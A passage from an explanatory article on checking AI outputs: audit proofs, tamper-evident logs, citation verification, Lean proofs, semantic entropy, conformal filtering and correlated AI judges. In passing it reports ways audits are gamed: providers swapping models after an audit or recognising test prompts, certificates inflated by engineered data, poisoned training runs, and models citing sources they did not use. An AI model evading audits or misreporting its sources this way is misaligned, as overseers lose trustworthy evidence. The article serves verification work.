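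The bank's proof is quite narrow. It covers a rounded version of the model, which Scaramuzza and colleagues say can differ from the original by up to one part in 1,000. That could change the decision for an applicant right at the cut-off. They also warn of a "deployment integrity gap", in which a company can prove things about the audited model while running a different one for customers. A proof attached to every output would close this gap for those outputs, if the recipient confirms that it refers to the approved model and to the input and output she has. But it wouldn't show that the applicant's stated income was true.

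### Can anyone reconstruct the run?

Investigators may have to examine a decision years after it was made, when the model is no longer in use, so they need a log they can trust. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If an operator alters Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. The operator could hide the change by rebuilding the chain from Monday onwards, so the company must also regularly deposit the latest hash with someone outside it. If anyone then rewrites an entry made before a deposit, the rebuilt chain won't match the deposited hash.

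Hashing takes little computation, but storing years of patient data securely is expensive. A hash chain can't reveal a run that the operator never logged. Giving each user a signed receipt would help, because the user could then prove that an output missing from the log belonged there.

Even with a complete log, an investigator who reruns a prompt may not get the same text. The model usually draws its tokens at random, so she needs the random seed as well as the model version, the settings and the full prompt. If the system searched the web, she also needs the results it received.

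Another difficulty is that computers round very large and very small numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. With 16 significant digits, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. When a provider processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text that follows then diverges.

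In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After they rewrote the model's routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

A mismatch between a regenerated output and the record doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the record. Logging the original output is safer than counting on regenerating it.

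Training is even harder to repeat exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that nobody can retrain a model and expect the hashes to match, so a compromised signer could issue valid-looking records for a poisoned training run. It suggests using hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and compression, and relying on signed statements only for the training itself.

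Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It doesn't require hash chains or enough detail to repeat a run. Under the amended timetable, which Uuk reports, high-risk duties apply to credit scoring from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. A law firm's research tool isn't normally high-risk, although a system that helps judges interpret the law can be.

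Related articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. Unless financial rules or the bank's own policy require longer, the log for a five-year loan could be deleted before the borrower defaults.

### What a dishonest provider can exploit

Cryptographic proofs appeal to companies and regulators as a way to get accountability without disclosure. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that this promise can be misleading. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to make it checkable by computer, and the paper argues that they do so using shared, unexamined assumptions. In their view, the resulting methods contain systematic fallacies that leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process too much.

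*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loophole in protocols that let a company prove its secret model is accurate on an audit dataset. By engineering the training data, the researchers could certify a model as more than 99% accurate although it scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proof was valid, but it covered only the audit dataset, and the auditor wanted to know how the model would perform in use.

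Luck and colleagues also designed a protocol that closes this loophole and proved that it meets a stricter definition of security. Better cryptography can therefore fix at least some of these assumptions, but not all of them, because a proof about a calculation can't establish that a patient's blood sample was labelled correctly before anyone entered the result.

The best reply to Paris and colleagues is that even a narrow proof rules out particular lies. In the system that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, the check fails if a bank swaps the committed model, uses inputs outside the approved set or tries to pass off an old proof as a new one. If a bank rejects an applicant using an unapproved model, it can't prove that the approved model rejected him on the same data unless that model would also have rejected him. This helps an applicant who wants to challenge the decision.

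Paris and colleagues also accept verification, but they want more rigorous processes that include non-technical checks. Their criticism applies most strongly to certificates that seem to cover a whole system, as in Luck's example, and much less to a proof about one run. In both cases, the auditor has to check exactly what the company has proved.

### What each method proves

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
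|---|---|---|
| Signed content record (C2PA) | Who signed the record, and that the file hasn't changed since | Whether the signer was honest; where files without a record came from |
| Text watermark | That a marked model was probably involved | Whether it wrote or only edited the text; who used it |
| AI-text detector | Nothing for certain; it gives a probability based on style | Who wrote the particular text |
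| Model-substitution test | That a service's answers differ from a reference model's, if the test finds a difference | Which model gave a particular answer; whether the provider recognises test prompts |
| Secure hardware | That the approved program and model ran on the stated input, if the chip is sound | Whether someone has extracted the chip's key; whether the input was true |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed model gives this output for this input, up to rounding | Whether the input was true; what the company runs for other customers |
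| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed the entries since the operator deposited the hash | Whether the operator logged every run, and logged it truthfully |
| Exact rerun | That the recorded model and settings reproduce the output | Why a rerun differs, if it does |

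## Testing claims against sources, calculations and proofs

An investigator may know which model wrote a discharge letter, and even be able to regenerate it word for word, without knowing whether the drug dose in it is right. To check the dose, she has to compare it with something outside the model: a source, a calculation or a formal proof. Sources give the weakest evidence, because a source can support a claim and still be wrong. Proofs give the strongest, but few claims in hospitals, courts and banks can be stated precisely enough to prove.

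### Four questions about a source

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, warns that a list of citations can make an answer look traceable when it isn't. It separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A careful checker also asks what the answer left out.

Software can do most of the work of checking that a source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested every web address that ten models and research agents had cited. (A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations.) If a page didn't load, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A saved copy meant that the link had probably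 gone stale. If there was no copy, the address had probably never existed. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of addresses had neither a working page nor a saved copy, though this would include any real page that had gone offline without being archived.

In a separate test, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine failed to load, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. When Rao and colleagues let three models use a tool to check and correct their own links, confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20%, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

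A reference to a real paper can still have the wrong authors, year or journal. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked the model's references for orthopaedic guidelines against PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. A typing error counted as much as an invented author, so this figure is a poor measure of how many references were unusable. The study also didn't check whether the papers supported the recommendations, so it treats 49.34% as an upper bound on reliability.

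To check whether a source supports a claim, someone has to read the source. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer that recommended 360 joules as the starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. American resuscitation guidelines do give 360 joules for monophasic devices, so the claim was correct even though the cited source didn't support it. When a citation fails this check, the reader needs other evidence to tell whether the claim is true.

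The source may also be out of date. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* reports a small test in which GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022 and 2023, while Gemini drew mostly on those from 2021 and 2022. A doctor has to check for a newer edition or a retraction. A lawyer has to check whether later decisions overruled the case, usually with a citator, a database that tracks how courts have treated it. A source's authority also depends on what it is used for. For example, a well-run trial in young adults may be a poor guide to treating an 85-year-old.

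Omissions are the hardest errors to find. Suppose a summary reports that a drug cut heart attacks by 20% and cites the right page, but the next paragraph on that page reports twice as many serious bleeds. Every claim in the summary matches the source, so checking the claims one by one won't reveal the omission. The checker has to read the source first and decide what a patient would need to know. If the bleeding figures are in a different paper, she has to search for them without knowing whether they exist, much as a lawyer does when checking whether a cited case is real.

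### How automatic citation checkers work

Most automatic checkers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and match each one with its citation.
2. Retrieve the cited page, or the passages most likely to be relevant.
3. Ask a language model whether the text supports the claim.

Errors can enter at every step. The checker in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but the rule can mark a sentence as unsupported when the citation was never meant to cover it. If the retrieval step misses the relevant paragraph, the judge may reject a claim that the source supports.

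The verdict also depends on the judge's instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes a prompt that tells the judge to count a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Onweller and colleagues use a stricter checker, which fails any claim if the source contradicts or omits its facts, or if the judge is uncertain. The defibrillator claim would probably pass the first test and fail the second. Two studies can therefore report very different citation scores for equally good citations.

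Judges make mistakes as well. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of supported claims and wrongly accepted 10% of unsupported ones, a system whose sources supported 84% of its claims would score about 77%, and one at 36% would score about 39%. The first system would still score far higher, but a reader checking a particular claim would face a 10% chance that the verdict on it was wrong.

### How often the cited source supports the claim

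*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran SourceCheckup, the best-known medical test, on seven models. The models answered 800 medical questions, and SourceCheckup split the responses into statements and checked these against the sources in the same response, 58,000 pairs of statements and sources in all. Doctors independently reviewed a sample. Stanford HAI reports that in an earlier version of the project, the AI judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

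Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses had at least one such statement.

Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some responses. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 3% of ten-statement responses would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's responses were. If responses are of similar length, roughly 60% of the statements in the remaining responses lack support. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement should therefore be much more suspicious of the rest of that response.

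The problem persists in newer models. Onweller's team tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 130 research questions. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But only 39–77% of the cited claims passed the fact check.

When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed relevant, so a reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right topic learns very little about the claim. But the test is strict, so some of the failed claims will be true but poorly cited, and the results don't show how many.

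In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied where errors arise in research agents. These agents divide the work among components that summarise web pages, components that write notes, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. In the three systems they tested, components that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in about 1–15% of sampled sentences, while one that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of these were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes.

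Their automatic judge matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But two changes based on the diagnosis raised the share of claims with adequate citations by five percentage points. The researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another component's notes. A human checker should also go to the original page, even when the agent's notes are easier to read.

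### Correct citations the model did not use

The sources an answer cites may not be the ones that shaped it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and reported it for up to 57% of citations.

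Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. They gave a small open model a question and five passages, and it answered with citations. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

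Citations moved to the altered passage for 3% to 15% of claims, depending on the dataset. Three research agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The controls matter because in one variant 79–90% of answers cited the altered passage, but all of them had cited it before the change.

The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a source. It doesn't quite show that the original citation was unfaithful, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

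A doctor who only wants to know whether a dose is right doesn't need to know whether the model used the source it cites, since a reliable source that supports the dose is good evidence either way. But a hospital that wants to find every answer that relied on a retracted paper does need to know, because a search for the citation will miss answers that used the paper and cited something else.

### Recomputing a number

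A calculation has an advantage over a source because the checker can work out the answer herself. She should take the figures from the original record, write down the definition and units, do the calculation with ordinary software and compare her result with the AI's. If she copies the figures from the AI's output, she will find only errors in the arithmetic.

Suppose a drug's dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and an AI assistant recommends 770 mg for a patient whose weight is recorded as 154. Repeating the multiplication wouldn't reveal a mistake, because it is correct. But the scale showed 154 pounds, which is 70 kilograms, so the right dose is 350 mg. An automatic limit on implausible weights wouldn't catch this, because some adults weigh 154 kilograms. A nurse can find the mistake by checking the scale or the weight from an earlier visit.

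Definitions cause similar trouble. If a company's sales rise from 100 to 150 one year and fall to 75 the next, its average annual growth is 0%, because it grew 50% and then shrank 50%. Yet its sales fell by a quarter overall. Both calculations are right, but an investor asking how the company was doing would want the second.

Having the model write a formula and a spreadsheet run it prevents most arithmetic slips, so the checker can concentrate on whether the formula uses the right rows and the right definition. Recomputation works well for doses, tax bills, interest payments and damages calculations, provided the original data exist and the checker has access to them, but it can't correct errors in those data.

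Some answers take too much work to recompute but come with evidence that makes them easy to check. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* (2026) proposes that AI systems supply such evidence with every answer, in a form that suits the field. For computational problems, it suggests certificates. Suppose an AI system claims that a ward needs at least four nurses to cover ten shifts, and each nurse can work at most three. Three nurses can cover only nine shifts, so the claim is right. A rota that covers all ten shifts with four nurses shows that four are enough.

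### What a proof assistant checks

The nurse example is a short proof. The proof assistant Lean, described earlier, can check long ones. It does this with a small core program, the kernel, which anyone can rerun.

Lean lets users mark unfinished steps with "sorry" and carry on, so a file can look complete when part of the proof is missing. A checker should search for that word and for any extra axioms, since someone could use an axiom to assume the difficult part.

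A formal statement may differ from the question people care about, a problem called the specification gap. Suppose a bank wants proof that its payment software never lets an account go below zero. Someone writes the statement in Lean and represents balances as natural numbers, which are never negative. In Lean, subtraction with natural numbers stops at zero, so 300 minus 500 is 0. The theorem is then true of any program, including one that pays out £500 from an account with £300 in it, so a correct proof doesn't show that the bank's software prevents overdrafts.

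A theorem can be equally useless if its conditions contradict each other. Lean will accept a proof that every loan lasting both under three years and over five years is profitable, because no such loan exists.

No kernel can detect these mistakes, because the bank's real question isn't in the file. But people can look for them by reading the statement and all the definitions it uses, testing it on cases with known answers (such as a £500 withdrawal from a £300 balance), and proving that at least one case meets all the conditions. A second person can also translate the question separately, and people can then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. This comparison won't reveal a mistake if both translators misunderstood the question in the same way.

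### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics shows how much difference a formal proof makes. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

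In August, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the keyword Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing proof. In the later release, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, which is why some reports count 719. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, relaying reporting by Retraction Watch, says a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores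 y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only the problems that someone had found within about a day, so it isn't an error rate. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

Without a Lean proof, a mathematician has to follow the whole argument rather than just read the statement and its definitions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February that correctness is hard to establish for research-level problems without expert review. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. His concern is with the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Another mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, according to a colleague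 whom Infobae cites.

The remaining proofs can therefore be verified, but only slowly. If 58% of the families have no Lean proof for their main result, about 216 families still need checking. If each took an expert two weeks, which is only a guess, one person would need more than eight years to check them all. Formalising them may be quicker. Mint reported that OpenAI, which claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

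A Lean proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Lean couldn't have caught this because the false claim was about the literature, not the mathematics.

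### Insurance, tax and clinical rules as logic

Some rules in insurance, tax and medicine are precise enough for a computer to apply. One person or model translates the rule into logic, and another translates the facts of the case into the same terms. A program called a solver then works out what the rule implies for the case. The solver rarely makes mistakes, so most errors come from the two translations.

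Researchers have been translating tax law into code for years. In 2020, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published a set of invented American tax cases and a program they had written by hand in Prolog, a logic programming language, to solve them all. Language models of the time did poorly on the same cases in plain English. In 2021, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language that lets lawyers and programmers work on a statute together. When they used it to encode the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug that human translators had introduced into the official implementation, which was already in use.

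AI models can now do some of the translating. In a 2024 experiment by Kant and colleagues, GPT-4o failed to turn a simple health insurance contract into working logic. The newer o1-preview succeeded, but a single contract can't show how often a model would get it right. Amazon sells a service that checks AI answers against rules translated in this way, and advertises accuracy of up to 99%. Even at 99%, an insurer with 100,000 claims would get about 1,000 wrong.

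A checklist can be enough for clinical rules. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that turns a guideline into a checklist and has a language model evaluate a medical record against each item. The model was poor at suggesting which guideline to use, so medical experts are involved at that step.

Small translation errors can change a patient's treatment. A common stroke-risk score gives one point for ages 65 to 74 and two points for ages 75 and over. If a translator writes "over 75" for the second rule, a man of exactly 75 matches neither rule and gets no points for his age. If he has no other risk factors, his score drops from 2 to 0. Doctors usually recommend a blood thinner at 2 but usually don't at 0. Tests with patients aged 70 and 80 would miss this error, so testers should include patients at each boundary.

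A simplification that seems reasonable can cause serious mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The law required their income to be assessed each fortnight, but the system often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, and properly claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The division was correct, but the government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

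Many rules also contain terms that nobody can translate fully. If a policy covers "medically necessary" treatment, a doctor can decide whether the treatment was necessary, and the program can then apply the waiting periods, limits and exclusions. If the insurer and the patient disagree about necessity, the solver can't settle the dispute, because it checks only the other conditions.

### Prognoses, legal judgments and forecasts

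Suppose the patient from the first section asks her chatbot for a source, and it cites a study in which people with her illness survived for a median of 24 months. Her doctor confirms that the study exists, supports the figure and reflects current treatment, and he recalculates the median from the published data. These checks don't verify her prognosis of "about two years", because half of the people in the study lived longer than 24 months and the study can't show whether she will.

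If an AI predicts that a tenant will win, a lawyer can check every case supporting the prediction, and a solver can confirm that the notice period was too short. Neither check shows how a judge will weigh conflicting witnesses. For legal questions, *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* proposes structured arguments that make an answer at least "rationally defensible". This standard is useful for a memo, but it doesn't show which side will win, because the arguments on both sides can meet it.

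A bank can check more of a credit forecast than the patient can of her prognosis, but only the parts that don't concern the future. It can recompute an applicant's debt-to-income ratio from his payslips and, if its model is simple enough, prove that more debt never improves a score.

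## Judging an output when there is nothing to compare it with

A bank can't look up whether an applicant will repay a loan. A doctor on a night shift may not find a source on a rare drug interaction, even though the answer exists somewhere. To check an AI's output, both can use only the model that produced it and perhaps a few other models.

Models give some evidence about their own errors, which can show a checker which outputs to suspect. This evidence is weaker than a source or a calculation, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

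### Asking the same question ten times

A model that doesn't know a fact often gives a different answer each time, as one did when Kalai and colleagues asked it for a birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a measurement:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on.
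2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

Without the second step, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers, and the model would look unsure of something it knows. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, then

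semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose a doctor asks which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a question that Farquhar and colleagues use as an example. Seven answers say KRAS G12C, which is correct, two say G12D and one says G12V. (The split is invented.) The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten matching answers would score 0, and ten different ones would score 2.30. From a score of 0.80, the doctor knows to look the drug up, but she still doesn't know which answer is right.

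Now suppose the model learned the wrong mutation from its training data and answers G12D all ten times. The one group has a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten identical correct answers would get the same score. Asking a hundred times wouldn't help. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, but not systematic ones.

Ten samples can also miss an arbitrary error. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten samples will still match about 35% of the time.

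Farquhar and colleagues averaged their results over 30 combinations of models and question sets. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, semantic entropy rated the incorrect one as less certain 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A method that asks the model whether its own answer is true scored 70%.

Those models are now old. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation the method needs by estimating the entropy with Bayesian statistics, but later work suggests that consistent errors are a serious problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers that models had given a probability of at least 95%. Among these, checking whether repeated answers agreed was close to chance at separating right from wrong, scoring 54% for one small model and 52% for another. In one class of errors, more than 68% persisted through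 ten resamplings. A measure based on how the model spread its probability over all possible tokens reached 69% and 73%, but many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities.

Long texts are also harder to check because a model continues from whatever it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that came straight after it. In four small Qwen models, the later claims had 28–34% lower semantic entropy, although they were nearly four times as common. This is a single-author preprint, and larger models may behave differently. But if a model invents a diagnosis in a discharge letter, a semantic entropy check might flag the diagnosis and miss the treatment plan based on it. A reader who sees a flagged claim should therefore also check the claims that follow it.

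Semantic entropy is even less informative about forecasts, because it measures how much the answers vary, not how much the outcomes do. If the patient asks her chatbot for a prognosis ten times and reads "about two years" each time, the entropy is 0, but she needs to know that people with her illness may survive for anything from two months to ten years.

### Deleting the least certain claims

Software can also delete the uncertain claims and keep the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to do this with a guaranteed success rate. The method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a cut-off.

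Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% of its AI-written answers to contain no false claims:

1. It collects 99 past answers, splits them into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, such as the number of times the claim reappears when the model answers again.
2. Experts label every claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, the hospital finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims.
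4. It sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
5. In every new answer, software deletes the claims that score below this cut-off.

A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same mix as the 99 labelled ones, this value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So there is a 90% chance that it takes one of the lowest 90 places, in which case the hospital's cut-off is high enough to remove every false claim from the answer.

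In general, with *n* labelled answers and a tolerated failure rate of α, the hospital takes the cut-off in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are. If they were random, the method would meet it by deleting nearly everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Better scores let the hospital keep more of the text.

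Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 labelled questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, they raised the share of fully correct answers from under a third to about 80% by removing about half the claims. An improvement of 15 percentage points required removing about a quarter of the claims for general-knowledge questions and about a tenth for mathematics. In one journalist's biography, the method removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations.

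A deletion can be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose a summary states that a patient has pneumonia and is allergic to penicillin. If the allergy gets a low score, the software deletes it, and the remaining summary, though entirely true, might lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to keep more of the useful content by steering the model towards high-scoring answers as it writes. It reports that answers are more useful at the same target, especially when claims depend on one another.

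### Why the guarantee doesn't cover one patient

The 90% is an average over all the questions the hospital might receive, so it can hide poor results for a small group, as overall accuracy did for the self-employed loan applicants. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) applied conformal prediction to photographs of skin, producing a set of possible diagnoses for each one. The sets included the right diagnosis less often than the target for melanoma but more often for ordinary moles, so the overall average still met the target.

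A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group, but it then needs labelled examples from each one. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine per group. With only eight, the formula gives the ninth-lowest cut-off, which doesn't exist, so the hospital would have to delete everything. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) describes repairs of this kind for predictions about Alzheimer's disease. They restored the promised rate for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 labelled patients.

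A group that contains only the case being judged has no labelled examples. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can give an exact guarantee for every individual prompt from finite data without strong assumptions. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), which pools patients whose predictions are similarly uncertain, acknowledges that exact 90% coverage may be unattainable for an individual patient.

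Even the average holds only while conditions stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on newer open models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss, in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. When they set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to another model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most noticeably in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough of these false claims in the labelled set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

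Conformal prediction can miss its target even when the provider keeps the same model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, where conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers. The target was for 90% of the sets to include the right answer. When the settings matched those used for calibration, 90.2% did. Changing only the compression of the model's weights or the temperature, which controls how widely the model spreads its probabilities, lowered the average to 63.9%. The effect varied a lot, and some mismatches did little harm, but a hospital may never learn that its provider has compressed the model.

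### Asking a second model

Developers often have one model grade another's output because AI judges are much cheaper than experts. In GDPval, the test of professional tasks described earlier, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts on about 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on about 71%. The grader could therefore stand in for an expert almost as well as another expert could, though experts often disagreed on these tasks.

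AI judges also have biases. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own model family.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

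The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because weaker models also had a vote, and a lawyer without the answer key wouldn't know which model was best. Still, the shared errors greatly affect what she can conclude when models agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and agree on a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is about 98% likely to be right.

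Suppose instead that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Both models are then right 72% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 10.4% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore 87% likely to be right, compared with 80% for one model alone and the 98% the lawyer might have expected.

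Using models from different companies doesn't reliably solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers, but the comparison covered only 46 questions and wasn't statistically significant.

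A second model helps more if it has evidence that the first one lacked. If it reads the cited court decision, it can catch an error that both models would make from memory, but in that case the lawyer also has a source to compare the answer with.

### What unlabelled outputs can't show

Resampling and AI judges share a limit, which Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, sets out in a short proof about calibration.

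Suppose a bank's model scores 1,000 applicants in each of two towns. The applications are identical, and the model gives every applicant a 4% risk of default. In the first town, 40 people default, as predicted. In the second, a factory closes and 200 people default. An auditor who checks the scores before anyone misses a payment sees the same data in both towns.

Any method that uses only these data must give the same result for both towns. The model's probabilities have no error in the first town and are off by 16 percentage points in the second. If the method estimates an error of 8 points, it is wrong by 8 points in each town. Any other estimate is wrong by more than that in at least one town. Repeating the method or using a more capable judge doesn't help, because the input is the same. Only labelled answers, in this case records of who defaulted, can distinguish the two towns.

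Wang estimates the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and puts the worst possible error in that estimate at 50 percentage points or more. An error that large requires a model that always claims certainty and is either always right or always wrong. If a model always states 90% confidence, the gap can be at most 90 points, so an estimate of 45 would never be wrong by more than 45.

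The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but this proof is only a few lines long and readers can check it. Wang's claim that evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration" is true only in the worst case. The theorem shows that for any such method, some situation will mislead it, but not how common such situations are. In Wang's tests on exam questions, three models were more accurate when they were more confident, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95.

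The theorem also doesn't rule out sorting answers by how likely they are to be wrong, as semantic entropy does. A judge may have learned relevant facts in training, and its verdicts can be useful if someone has measured how often they are right. Measuring this requires labelled answers. Farquhar and colleagues needed them to calculate the 79% figure, and a hospital that wants to know whether the figure applies to its own discharge letters must label some of those letters. Wang also calculates how many labels an auditor needs.

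### Reading the model's reasoning

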